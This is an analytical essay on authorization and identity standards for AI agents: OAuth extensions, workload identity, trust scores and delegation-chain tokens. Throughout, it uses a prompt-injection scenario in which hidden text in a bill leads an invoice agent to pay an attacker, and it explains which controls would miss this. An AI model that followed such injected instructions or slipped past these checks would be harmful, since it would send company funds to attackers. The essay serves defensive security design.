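OAuth treats two different identifiers as two unrelated clients. If the vendor only moves its document to a new address, the login service treats its agent as a new client, and Tom may have to approve it again. The service still treats the agent as the same client if the vendor replaces the model and rewrites the prompt but keeps the address.

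The login service can watch the metadata document and revoke tokens or ask for new consent when it changes. Parecki and Smith leave this to the operator, because changes are often harmless. For instance, vendors should replace their keys from time to time. Watching the document can also miss a new model or prompt, since neither need change the document.

Other credentials can identify a running instance. Otsuka and colleagues describe workload identity systems such as SPIFFE, which check a process before giving it its own certificate or token. They say this "authenticates the container and not the content". According to them, most identity-related vulnerabilities are in the agent's configuration (its prompt, tools and credentials), which an attacker can alter or misuse without touching the model.

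South suggests adding fields such as `agent_model`, `agent_provider` and `agent_version` to an agent's identity token. If Books Agent's model changed, the payments server could then move it to a lower tier until someone had tested the new model. This seems worthwhile, but the issuer needs a way to confirm the values, and these three fields don't cover the agent's prompt or tools.

### Posture assessment

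The issuer can check some of this itself. Kasselman and colleagues call this posture assessment: when the issuer creates or renews a credential, it evaluates evidence about the agent, its software and the environment it runs in. Suppose the login service does this for the invoice agent at 09:00. It might check:

- a hash of the program, against the version that the company built;
- a report from the cloud platform that the program is running in the company's own account;
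- a signed statement from the hardware that the agent's private key is in a secure chip.

The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which identifier and attributes the credential contains, and how long it lasts. Kasselman and colleagues don't require any particular evidence. They consider one signal sufficient for some deployments but want several independent ones where the risk is higher.

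All of this describes the agent at 09:00. If an intruder replaces the program at 09:10, the token remains valid until 10:00. Tokens with shorter lifetimes reduce this problem because the issuer can repeat the assessment at each renewal.

They don't help against prompt injection. Suppose the agent reads the bill with the hidden instruction at 09:20. The program, the cloud account and the key are unchanged since the login service checked them, so a new assessment at 09:21 would also succeed. Even if the login service had a hash of the prompt and the tool list, the hash would only reveal changes to those, and the bill is in neither.

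Hardware makers and cloud platforms report this evidence in different formats. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes converting it into four assurance levels:

| Level | Where the agent's keys are |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software |
| AL1 | In the platform's key store without dedicated hardware, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware |
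| AL3 | In a hardware-isolated environment that also protects the agent's code and measures the software |

A receiver could then write a rule such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval" without understanding each format. Ganesan has not yet built the full system. The levels mainly describe how hard it is to steal a key or tamper with the software, and an AL3 agent can still follow the instruction in the bill.

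### A policy for the payments server

With this information, the company could set up three tiers:

| Tier | Requirements | Limit per payment | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A valid token from the company's login service | No payments, may read invoices | None |
| Standard | The company has approved the client or its domain, and the client proves a private key to the login service | €500 | €1,000 |
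| High | All of the above, plus pre-registration, a sender-constrained token and a successful posture assessment | €5,000 | €20,000 |

Here is how it applies to four callers, each with a token that includes `payments:create`:

| Caller | What the company knows | Tier | €300 bill | €1,200 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoice-agent` | Meets every requirement | High | Pay | Pay |
| Books Agent, hosted by the vendor | Metadata document on an approved domain, private key | Standard | Pay | Refuse |
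| Books Agent for desktop | Document on the same domain, localhost address, no private key | Basic | Refuse | Refuse |
| "Invoice Agent" | Registered itself through Dynamic Client Registration | Basic | Refuse | Refuse |

The two versions of Books Agent come from the same vendor but are in different tiers, because another program on Tom's computer could impersonate the desktop version. The invoice agent is in the High tier only if the company replaces its bearer token with a sender-constrained one. With the bearer token from the earlier examples, it would be in the Standard tier at best and could not pay Maria's €1,200 bill.

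A tier can only narrow what the user granted. If Maria had allowed the invoice agent only to read invoices, it could not make payments in any tier. The daily limits are necessary because an agent could otherwise split a large payment into many small ones.

This policy stops the €12,000 transfer whoever sends it. It doesn't stop the invoice agent from paying €1,200 to the wrong account, because the tier depends on the caller, not the payee. Hidden text in a bill can do the most damage through the agent whose identity the company has verified best. Here the loss could reach €20,000 a day, a limit the company can choose in advance.

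### Scores that change with behavior

The tiers above change only when the company edits its policy or learns something new about a client. Microsoft's open-source *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), in public preview since April 2026, also takes the agent's past behavior into account.

The toolkit gives each agent a score from 0 to 1,000. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* computes it from four components, each on the same scale:

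```
score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success
      + 0.25 × behavior   + 0.15 × identity
```

Agents with a score below 300 are untrusted. The higher tiers are probationary (from 300), standard (500), trusted (700) and verified partner (900). An agent with a registered cryptographic identifier starts at 600 if it has a verified sponsor and at 450 if it has no sponsor. An agent that the system finds running unregistered starts at 200. An agent created by a trusted agent starts with 70% of its parent's score.

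The guide lists penalties for each component, and the weights determine how much they reduce the total:

| Event | Penalty to the component | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | 50 (compliance) | 17.5 |
| Failed task | 100 (task success) | 25 |
| Detected anomaly, such as unexpected tool use | 200 (behavior) | 50 |
| Expired credentials | 200 (identity) | 30 |

After a violation, an agent with a clean record regains 10 points a day. No score can rise by more than 50 points a day, and promotion to a higher tier takes at least seven days of observation. An agent that is inactive for more than a week loses 2 points a day, down to a floor.

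Operators then set a minimum score for each type of action. The guide's moderate settings require a score of 200 to read data, 500 to write it and 700 to deploy software. They have no entry for payments, so the company would have to choose its own minimum.

Identity counts for little in this formula. An agent with expired credentials, no registered identifier and an unverified sponsor, but an otherwise perfect record, would score 910 and be a verified partner. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), the toolkit's draft specification, prevents this by first requiring a separate cryptographic handshake, which fails if the caller isn't in the registry. The receiver also uses the registry's score and ignores any score the caller reports for itself. The toolkit applies the result the same way to A2A tasks and MCP tool calls.

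Suppose the invoice agent has a perfect score and pays €1,200 to the account in the hidden text. The payment is within its limit, so it complies with the policy, and the task succeeds. If the toolkit detects an anomaly, the score drops to 950, but the agent is still a verified partner. The toolkit can also quarantine an agent, but the specification's default triggers are more than 100 calls in a minute, 20 failures in a row or 10 requests for capabilities the agent doesn't have. A single wrong payment triggers none of them. Such a score seems better suited to catching agents that misbehave repeatedly.

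Microsoft's documents also give different starting scores for new agents. In the guide, a registered agent with a sponsor starts at 600, while in the specification, new agents start at 500 and the score has five components instead of four. According to mosiddi, new agents begin in the lowest of four access levels, for scores under 400. A score of 500 meets the default minimum of the toolkit's Microsoft MCP trust server, but not the specification's default of 700 for trusting another agent. All these thresholds are configurable, so a company that receives a score of 500 from a partner would need to know how the partner calculated it before deciding what the agent may spend.

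## The view that existing identity standards are enough if fully applied

The company can fix some of the problems described so far with existing identity standards, without a trust score. The invoice agent missed the High tier because it used a bearer token, and the desktop version of Books Agent stayed in Basic because it had no private key. The standards have remedies for both. Kasselman and colleagues think that much of the trouble with agent identity can be fixed in the same way, and that companies should apply the existing standards in full before anyone invents new ones.

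Lombardo, a co-author of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, argues in *Assembly Required* that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." He complains that new proposals for agent identity kept starting from first principles and redesigning token formats and credential lifecycles that the industry already had. Lombardo works at AWS, and his five co-authors work at Defakto Security, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft and replaced it with a working-group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The account below follows the July 2026 text.

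### An agent as a workload

A workload is a running piece of software, such as a server process. Companies have given workloads identities for years so that internal services can verify which service is calling them. On this view, the invoice agent is another workload. It uses a language model between calls, but the payments server only receives requests from a program.

The IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a rival draft, notes that ordinary software knows at build time which services it will call and what permissions it needs, while an agent discovers them as it works. It therefore proposes a new protocol in which every agent signs its requests with its own key and needs no prior registration.

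Lombardo accepts the difference and adds that a single task often crosses several organizations, and that copies of an agent may exist for only seconds. But he treats all this as a change in the risks and still considers the agent a workload. He seems to be right about identification, since how a server recognizes its caller doesn't depend on how the caller chose the request. Authorization is harder because the choice of request does matter there.

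Kasselman and colleagues arrange the existing standards in a stack that they call an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). Each layer relies on the ones above it in this table:

| Layer | What it settles | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent this is | `spiffe://company.example/agents/invoice` |
| Credentials | How the agent can prove it | A certificate or signed token tied to a private key |
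| Provisioning | How it gets and renews the proof | The company's platform checks the program, then issues a short-lived credential |
| Authentication | How it proves its identity to a service | It uses the private key when it connects or sends a request |
| Authorization | What it may do, and for whom | An OAuth token that names Maria |
| Monitoring and remediation | What it did, and whether its access should change | An audit log, and less access if the risk rises |

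Policy and compliance apply to all the layers: a company sets rules for each and then measures whether its systems follow them.

The last layer requires more than ordinary logging. For each decision, the log must record the agent, the user, the tool, the requested action, the outcome, the time and any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and it must make tampering evident. Services can also send each other security signals, for instance when the company disables Maria's account. A service that receives one must stop relying on tokens it has stored.

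### One identifier and short-lived credentials

Every agent gets exactly one WIMSE identifier, a web-style address that is unique within a trust domain (the systems that rely on one identity authority). The workload identity system SPIFFE already issues such identifiers. The identifier must stay the same for the life of the workload identity, so that older rules and log entries still refer to the same agent.

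How this identifier relates to the `client_id` in Maria's token is less clear. Bu (2026), in *[WIMSE] Re*, quotes a review by Yaron Sheffer, who supports the draft but asks when a service needs OAuth. Sheffer suggests that workload identity alone is enough for calls inside one trust domain when no user has delegated anything, and that OAuth is needed when a call has to carry a user's authority. Under that rule, an agent that tidies the company's own archive overnight would need only its certificate, and the invoice agent working for Maria would need a token as well. Sheffer said at a June meeting that the document felt like a "shopping list of standards", according to the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026).

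An identifier is of little use unless the agent can prove that it controls the identifier, so Kasselman and colleagues require a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key and has an explicit expiry time. They call static API keys an antipattern. These keys work for whoever holds them, don't convey an identity, usually last a long time and are awkward to replace. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

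Short lifetimes also reduce the need to revoke credentials. If the company retires the invoice agent, it can stop renewing the agent's credential, and the last one issued soon expires. The company would have to revoke an API key that has no expiry date.

Lombardo cites the workload identity federation now offered by OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake as a sign that the industry is moving this way. It lets a program present a credential from its own platform, so the program needs no stored API key. These offerings support the claim that the method works in practice. They are weaker evidence of a common standard, since a chair of the working group said at the IETF's July 2026 meeting that the three implementations differ.

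### Proof of possession

A key protects the agent only if the receiver checks that the caller has it. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates when they open the encrypted connection, and each proves that it holds the matching private key. This works well when the two connect directly, but not when another system sits between them. For example, a load balancer in front of the payments server may end the agent's connection and open a second one, so the server receives the load balancer's certificate instead of the agent's.

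In such cases, the agent can put the proof in the request. One option is a workload proof token, a small JWT that the agent signs with its private key. It names the intended receiver, expires quickly, and contains a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's identity token. It can also include a hash of the access token, so the receiver can check that the two belong together. Alternatively, the agent can use HTTP Message Signatures to sign parts of the request itself, including a digest of the body.

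OAuth can also build the constraint into the access token. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the login service adds a fingerprint of the agent's public key:

```
"cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I" }
```

The agent then signs a fresh proof for each request and includes its public key. The payments server hashes that key, compares the result with `jkt` and checks the signature. Without this field or an equivalent, an agent may prove its identity to the login service with a strong certificate and still receive an ordinary bearer token. Kasselman and colleagues don't make sender-constrained tokens mandatory, but they point to OAuth's security guidance, which recommends them.

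The rule that the language model must have no access to credentials belongs here too. Sheffer asked for it in his review, arguing that the model is the part of an agent most exposed to prompt injection. Bu would also put the keys in a separate component that can reject the model's requests. For example, that component might refuse to sign any payment to an account that isn't on the company's supplier list. This could stop the payment described in the hidden text even after the text had led the model to request it, but someone at the company would have to write the rule and maintain the list.

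### Transaction tokens

A payments server may look like one service from outside but consist of several, such as a gateway, a fraud check and a ledger. If the gateway passes Maria's access token to the other two, the token can also leak from either of them.

A transaction token avoids this. The gateway gives the access token to a transaction token service and gets back a token for this one payment. The IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2026) calls for exactly one such service, at least logically, in each trust domain that uses these tokens. A simplified token for a payment at 09:05 might look like this:

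```
{
  "aud":  "payments.internal",
  "sub":  "maria",
  "txn":  "c8f1-000118",
  "exp":  1796116020,
  "tctx": { "action": "create_payment",
            "amount": "1200.00 EUR",
            "payee":  "SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT-1" },
  "rctx": { "caller": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The signed transaction token includes the amount and payee, which Maria's access token lacked, and expires after two minutes. The fraud check and the ledger can both use it to confirm that they are handling the payment the gateway accepted. However, the service copies the amount and payee from the agent's request. If hidden text had already changed the account number, the transaction token would carry the attacker's account through every later check.

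### The leaked token

In the earlier example, an intruder found Maria's token in a log file at 09:10. The damage depends on the kind of token.

**A bearer token** works for the intruder until 10:00, as before. The tier policy limits the loss to €1,000 a day, because a caller with a bearer token is in the Standard tier at best.

**A sender-constrained token** is useless by itself, because the intruder has no key with which to sign the proof.

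If the log contains the agent's DPoP proofs as well as its tokens, someone who reads it may be able to reuse them. A DPoP proof covers the HTTP method and address of a request but not its body, and every MCP call to the payments server uses the same method and address. A proof made for reading an invoice would therefore also be valid for a payment. To prevent reuse, the server has to reject old proofs and remember the identifiers of recent ones. A signature that covers the body more directly prevents a proof made for one request from being used for a different one.

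An attacker can also take over the agent's machine. The intruder may be unable to copy a key out of secure hardware but still able to use the hardware to sign with it. Sender-constrained tokens protect against the more common accident, a token leaking from the agent's machine, but much less against an intruder who controls the machine.

**A transaction token** would have to leak from the ledger's log, because the invoice agent never holds one. The agent's own log would still need the protection just described. The token from 09:05 expired at 09:07, before the intruder found it. Even someone who read the log as it was being written could not present the token at the gateway as an access token, raise the amount or change the payee. With access to the company's internal network, they might send the same payment again, but the ledger can prevent that by refusing a transaction identifier it has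 already processed.

| In the log | What the thief can do with it alone | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Everything the key allows | Someone notices and replaces it |
| Bearer token | Read invoices, create payments within the server's limits | 10:00 |
| Sender-constrained token | Nothing | |
| Transaction token | At most repeat one payment, from inside the network | 09:07 |

This is the best argument for the view. The leak is the same in each row, but the damage falls from an open-ended loss to almost nothing. The mechanisms that reduce it require no theory of how language models behave.

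### Access across companies

The supplier's billing agent is in another trust domain, with its own login service. In the earlier example, the invoice agent obtained a token there in its own name, so the supplier could not tell that it was working for Maria. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) can carry her identity across:

1. Maria logs in at the company's login service, and the agent receives a signed statement of who she is.
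2. The agent sends this statement back to the company's login service and asks for access to the supplier's billing agent.
3. If company policy allows it, the login service issues a signed grant addressed to the supplier's login service.
4. The agent presents the grant there and receives an access token for the billing agent.

Maria doesn't have to log in again, and the supplier still decides what its token allows. The supplier's login service must trust the company's, so businesses mostly use this method to connect software services that already share a corporate login. MCP uses the method for access that an enterprise manages centrally. When there is no login statement, Kasselman and colleagues use a more general standard, which lets the agent exchange its current access token or transaction token for the grant.

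Ganesan notes that ID-JAG depends on the user's login session and carries no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on. The dependence on a login session matters for an agent that works overnight. At the July meeting, the working group heard a presentation on agents that need a user's files when nobody can reach the user, and several participants thought the problem belonged to the OAuth group instead. South made a similar distinction in 2025, writing that existing OAuth works well inside one trust domain while the agent works synchronously, but may not be enough when the agent crosses domains or works asynchronously.

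### Why a click is not authorization

Suppose the invoice agent displays a box that asks "Pay €1,200 to this supplier?" and Maria clicks Yes. The payments server didn't see the click. A faulty or compromised agent could report a click that never happened, or show her one amount and send another. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the agent to turn a local confirmation like this into an authorization that the login service issues, rather than treat the confirmation itself as sufficient.

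One way to do this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). The agent asks the login service to get Maria's approval, and the login service contacts her through a separate channel, for example with a notification on her phone. She replies directly to the login service, so the agent can't invent her answer. If she approves, the agent gets a token.

The fit is imperfect, as the draft says. In CIBA the client starts the process, but the payments server is often the first to detect that a particular payment needs approval. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell et al., 2026), which shares three authors with the AIMS draft, reverses the order. The payments server answers the request with a signed challenge for that operation. The agent passes the challenge to the authorization server, which obtains approval and issues a token that is good for one transaction.

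If the approval screen displays the account number, Maria might catch the hidden instruction in the bill, though this isn't very likely because few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart. Sheffer also points out that approval here, unlike an ordinary login code, is mainly meant to stop Maria's own agent from exceeding its authority rather than to stop an outsider from impersonating her. The screen therefore has to show her what the agent is about to do.

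### Which agents fit the model

The identity model suits software that a company builds and runs itself, but Sheffer doubts that it suits agents bought or rented from outside vendors. The company can inspect the invoice agent before giving it a credential, but it can do little to inspect the hosted Books Agent or control how long its identity lasts.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft, addresses part of this problem. On a platform that hosts many agents, the employee who creates an agent usually can't issue credentials at the services it will use. In practice, all of a customer's agents share one credential, and a service can't tell which of them acted. The draft proposes that the platform sign a short-lived statement for each agent. An administrator approves the platform once, and each service decides what an agent with a given role may do. The service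 can then tell the agents apart, but it still has to trust the platform's statements about them.

Speakers at the July meeting also disagreed over the definition. Most supported adoption, but one opposed it at that stage because the draft conflated definitions, and another asked whether a program with only a client identifier and a secret counts as a workload.

Some of the standards this view relies on were also unfinished in July 2026. Lombardo tells practitioners that the standards are written and the protocols mature, which is true of OAuth, mutual TLS and DPoP. But the WIMSE identifiers, credentials and proof tokens were still drafts, as were transaction tokens and ID-JAG, and the proof-token draft had made little progress since the WIMSE group's previous meeting. A company that wanted the whole stack in July would have had to build part of it on drafts that could still change.

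### The task and the policy

The main objection is that the draft by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't specify how "pay the bills that came in this week" becomes `payments:create`, and leaves policy to each deployment. A critic could fairly say that the draft standardizes the other steps but not the one where the €1,200 goes to the wrong account.

There are reasons for both omissions. For the first, the draft cites *The Mission Shaping Problem*, an essay by Karl McGuinness. It argues that a person who gives an agent a task is expressing an intent, which must be converted into rules a machine can evaluate. In this account the conversion happens before any authorization server or policy engine gets involved, so a draft about those components can reasonably start after it. A standard method for the conversion would also be premature, because no one yet knows how to do it reliably. *From Scopes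 To Intent*, a slide deck by Hingnikar and Aguiar of Okta, states that inferring intent is not a solved problem.

The work is already proceeding separately. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a task record that a person approves and that links an agent's tokens. The authorization server would derive the detailed permissions from this record.

Policy is left to each organization because rules depend on local risks, regulation and management. A limit of €5,000 may suit Maria's employer but make no sense for a bank. Companies also already run several authorization systems, and at the June meeting Kasselman wanted to leave room for them. *The Shape of Context in Agentic Authorization* (2026) adds that a finance system enforces its own policy regardless of what the agents upstream have concluded. The payments server would therefore still have to make its own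 decision even under a perfect common policy.

Sheffer objects that although policies differ between companies, the test is whether companies need a common language to exchange them, especially when a task crosses trust domains. This seems right. Local conditions are a good reason for a standard not to set the limit at €5,000, but they don't explain why the supplier's billing agent should have no standard way to read a limit that Maria's company has set.

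One answer keeps to the spirit of the draft and even shares an author with it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, also combine OAuth extensions, but they include a machine-readable policy in the token request. Their example allows an agent to add items to a shopping cart up to an amount of 50. In plain words, a policy for Maria's agent might be:

```
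allow create_payment
  if amount <= 1500 EUR
  and payee is in approved_suppliers
```

The payments server would check this on every call and refuse to pay the stranger. It would do so with an ordinary OAuth token, which supports the view that much of what agents need can be built from existing standards.

But in the workflow of Liu and colleagues, the agent submits the policy, and the authorization server then shows the user what the policy would allow. If the agent drafts the policy after its model has read the bill, the attacker's account may already be on the list of approved suppliers when Maria sees the request. The company would do better to take that list from its own supplier records, which the agent can't edit.

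## The view that tokens must record the chain of delegation

A policy on the payments server can limit what the invoice agent pays, but it is written for the case where the invoice agent makes the payment itself. Agents can delegate tasks to other agents. Suppose Maria gives her instruction to a planning agent, which asks the invoice agent to handle the week's bills. One bill is in dollars, so the invoice agent asks a currency agent to convert the amount and pay it. The currency agent then calls `create_payment` on the payments server for €1,200.

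An ordinary token identifies only one of these agents. This causes problems for anyone reading the logs later, and it can let an agent get around the company's limits. For instance, Tom's Books Agent may pay at most €500 at a time. If it asks the currency agent to pay €1,200, and the currency agent is in the High tier, the payments server identifies the caller as High-tier and pays. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) calls this a confused deputy, where a program uses its own authority to do something its caller could not have done directly.

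*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the general case the transitive delegation problem. After several hops, the receiver can authenticate the action, but the action has lost its connection to what the user authorized. People who hold this view want the token to preserve that connection.

### What the payments server sees

The simplest arrangement is token passthrough, in which each agent forwards the token it received. The login service issued the planning agent's token for use at the invoice agent. The invoice agent sends the same token to the currency agent, which sends it to the payments server. The token that reaches the payments server contains Maria's name, the planning agent's `client_id` and the wrong audience, but no record that two other agents took part.

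MCP forbids this, and its *Security Best Practices* explains why. Rate limits and other controls may depend on the token's audience, so a client could bypass them by using one token everywhere. The logs would also attribute the currency agent's calls to the planning agent. Without the audience check, a malicious service like the calendar server in the earlier example could reuse the tokens it receives.

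With impersonation, each agent gives the login service the token it received and gets back one addressed to the next service, so each token has the correct audience. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines this procedure. The last token has Maria as its subject and no field for an agent acting on her behalf, so the payments server treats the caller as Maria. A `client_id` may still identify the currency agent, but the token doesn't record the other two agents.

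The same exchange can also record delegation. The agent sends a second token that identifies itself, and the login service can add it to the new token in an `act` (actor) field, with the earlier agents nested inside:

```
{
  "sub":   "maria",
  "aud":   "https://payments.example",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "currency-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "invoice-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" }
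    }
  }
}
```

The payments server can now see everyone involved, but Jones makes the earlier actors informational only and requires the server to ignore them when it decides on access. So even if the chain listed Books Agent, the server could not use that to apply the €500 limit. The login service could apply the limit by issuing a narrower token, but the standard doesn't require that. *Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a delegation chain from attenuating it, which means narrowing the authority that passes along it.

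Two drafts would strengthen the token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds rules for extending the record at each hop. In its stricter profiles, every agent signs a proof of its own step, so the record doesn't depend on the authorization server alone. In the draft by Liu and colleagues, the authorization server checks that the next agent's policy is a subset of the previous policy, and then the delegating agent and the server both sign the hop.

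In the fourth arrangement, the agents contact the login service only for the first token. After that, each agent makes a token for the next one, and the new token can allow no more than the previous one.

| Arrangement | Whom the payments server sees | What limits the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | Maria and the planning agent | The planning agent's whole grant, if the server skips the audience check |
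| Impersonation | Maria, and perhaps the currency agent | The scope of the last token |
| Exchange with nested actors | Maria and all three agents | The scope of the last token |
| Narrowing chain | The key of each agent | The last token, which can't exceed any earlier one |

The last row lists "key" because Niyikiza's tokens identify their holders by public key. The company has to keep its own record of who holds each key.

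### A grant that shrinks at each hop

Suppose the login service issues the first token at 09:00, and the agents derive the other two within the next few minutes. All three tokens allow only `create_payment`:

| Holder | Maximum per payment | Payees | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | €5,000 | Suppliers 1, 2 and 3 | 10:00 |
| Invoice agent | €1,500 | Suppliers 1 and 2 | 09:30 |
| Currency agent | €1,250 | Supplier 1 | 09:10 |

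The last limit leaves €50 for changes in the exchange rate. In Niyikiza's format, the main fields of the currency agent's token would look like this:

```
{
  "exp": 1796116200,
  "del_depth": 2,
  "del_max_depth": 2,
  "par_hash": "hash of the invoice agent's token",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "the currency agent's public key" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
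      "create_payment": {
        "amount": { "constraint_type": "range", "max": 1250 },
        "payee":  { "constraint_type": "exact",
                    "value": "SUPPLIER-ACCOUNT-1" }
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The invoice agent signs this token with its own private key. The two depth fields are equal, so the currency agent can't delegate any further. It sends all three tokens to the payments server, along with a short proof signed with its own key. The server needs only the login service's public key to check them:

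1. It verifies the signature on the first token with the login service's key.
2. It verifies each later token with the key named in the token before it, and checks that `par_hash` matches that earlier token. The hash prevents someone from moving a token into a chain made for a different task.
3. It checks that no token allows more than the one before: no new tools, no looser limits on arguments and no later expiry. The depth must rise by exactly one and stay within the maximum.
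4. It compares the request with the last token. Since that token limits the amount and payee, the request must contain both and no other arguments.
5. It verifies the currency agent's proof, which covers the name of the tool and the exact arguments.

The server rejects the payment if any check fails. None of these steps requires a network call, but for payments the server must also record which proofs it has accepted so that nobody can replay one.

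Suppose the hidden text in a bill leads the invoice agent to put the attacker's account in the currency agent's token. The third check fails because the account isn't among the payees in the invoice agent's own token. This is an improvement on `payments:create`, but it comes mostly from the list of payees, since a single token with the same list would also have stopped the payment. The chain adds narrower permissions for later agents, so an intruder who takes over the currency agent can pay only one genuine supplier, and only until 09:10.

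The chain also helps in the case of Books Agent, because Books Agent would have to derive the currency agent's token from its own €500 grant. But this works only if the payments server refuses any broader token the currency agent holds in its own name.

On the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden objected that the earlier tokens stay valid. He asked what would stop the last agent from presenting the first token, which in this example has a €5,000 limit. Niki Aimable Niyikiza replied that each token is tied to its holder's key, so the currency agent would also need the planning agent's private key to use that first token.

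Madden preferred macaroons, an older kind of token that removes this risk in another way. Adding a restriction to a macaroon replaces the cryptographic tag that made the broader version usable. But whoever verifies a macaroon needs the issuer's secret or a service that has it. Niyikiza wants tokens that work across companies, where sharing that secret would be unwise.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

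Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, is a working implementation of a narrowing chain. AIP uses a signed JWT for a single call and Biscuit for a chain. Biscuit is an existing token format that lets each holder append a signed block of restrictions.

The first block sets the maximum permissions, budget, depth and lifetime. Each delegation adds a block that names both agents, narrows the grant and records the reason. The agent that finishes the work can append a completion block with a hash of the result and the cost. By default, the agent reports these itself and nobody else checks them.

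The restrictions are written in Datalog, a logic language. AIP's simplest profile can generate checks on tools, budget, depth and expiry without the user writing any Datalog. A list of allowed payees would need one of the richer profiles.

Prakash compares AIP with ten other approaches on seven properties. AIP is the only one with full marks, which isn't surprising since Prakash designed it to have all seven. The more specific comparisons are more useful:

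| Alternative | Where Prakash prefers it | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | People using services within one domain | Every domain needs an authorization server, and holders can't narrow tokens themselves |
| Macaroons | Simple restrictions among parties that trust each other | Anyone who can verify a token can also forge one |
| SPIFFE | Stable software in a company's own cluster | It needs dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents |

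Prakash also objects that OAuth token exchange leaves no record of the original chain, but nested `act` fields do record it when the authorization server includes them.

Prakash measured AIP's speed on one laptop. Verifying a single-call token took 0.049 milliseconds in the Rust version and 0.189 in the Python version, averaged over 1,000 runs. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain with five delegations took less than a millisecond. In a test with MCP over a local HTTP connection, a call with AIP took about 0.2 milliseconds longer than one with no authentication.

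In another test, one agent delegated to a second, and both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Over ten runs, AIP took an average of 2.35 milliseconds out of 2,749, or 0.086%, and the language model took almost all the rest.

These results show that AIP is fast enough, but they also weaken one argument for it. Prakash lists as an advantage that agents don't have to contact an authorization server at each hop. If a round trip to that server took 50 milliseconds, it would add less than 2% to the time the same task takes. Better reasons to avoid the server are that it may be unavailable, or that the next agent may belong to a company that uses a different one.

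For the security test, Prakash made 100 attempts at each of six attacks. AIP rejected all 600. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the six attacks, including forged and expired tokens, but missed delegation beyond the allowed depth and delegation without a stated reason. An ordinary JWT has no rules about either, so the difference mostly confirms that AIP enforces its own rules. None of the six attacks involved an agent misusing a permission it really had. Prakash didn't compare AIP with a full OAuth setup and lists that as future work.

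Prakash calls AIP complementary to MCP's use of OAuth. OAuth would authenticate the connection, while AIP would authenticate the delegation chain. The currency agent would send its usual access token and put the AIP token in a separate header.

### Task-based access control

AGNTCY starts from the task instead of the token format. In its task-based access control, an administrator writes rules for each calling agent using the names of real tools. A rule can allow a call, deny it or require approval. The company might let the currency agent call `get_exchange_rate` freely but require approval for `create_payment`. The system evaluates the rules on each call, so a change can take effect on the next call even if the agent's token is still valid.

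When a rule requires approval, the system stops the call and sends a notification to a registered device. According to AGNTCY, the notification shows the caller, the receiver and the tool. Maria would learn that the currency agent is trying to create a payment, but she would also need the amount and payee to decide whether to approve it.

Despite the name, these rules give an agent the same standing authority for every task. AGNTCY also wants authority that belongs to one task and ends with it. Its example of a suitable token contains the user, the nested actors, the A2A task identifier, the permitted action and resource, and a key that the caller must prove it holds. AGNTCY doesn't yet issue such tokens or connect its approvals to A2A's state for tasks that are waiting for authorization.

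In the finished system, Maria would see each approval request next to the task she originally delegated, which should help her decide. But the task is written in ordinary prose, so AGNTCY accepts that the payments server could enforce only the specific action and resource she approved.

### What a valid chain leaves open

A perfect chain proves that each agent received its authority from the one before, but not that any of them used it as Maria meant. Suppose hidden text in a bill leads the invoice agent to pay Supplier 1 for goods that never arrived. The payee is on every list, the amount is within every limit, and all the signatures are valid. Prakash and Niyikiza both say their tokens don't prevent this kind of misuse. Niyikiza adds that a compromised agent in the middle of the chain can choose restrictions that help an attacker while still following every rule.

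The limits also don't cap the total paid. The currency agent could pay Supplier 1 €1,250 several times before 09:10, because Niyikiza's tokens limit the arguments of a call but not the number of calls. AIP's budget is a ceiling for each token, and the verifier keeps no running total. The invoice agent could also derive ten tokens for ten currency agents, each with a limit below the invoice agent's own €1,500. To cap the total, the payments server would have to count payments made with all ten tokens against one daily limit.

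One reply is to put the purpose in the token. AIP requires the delegating agent to write a reason for every delegation, but it checks only that the field isn't empty. *SentinelAgent* (2026) includes the stated intent as text and as a vector, a list of numbers that lets software compare meanings. This might expose an agent that was asked to pay a bill and started deleting files. It seems less likely to catch payment of a false bill, since that looks much like payment of a real one.

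Liu and colleagues instead keep a signed record of what the user saw and approved, and each delegation can refer back to it. Maria's record would be in words she confirmed, so it would be better evidence than an agent's own explanation. The record would mostly help an investigator after the payment, because ordinary code can't reliably check a bill against a sentence.

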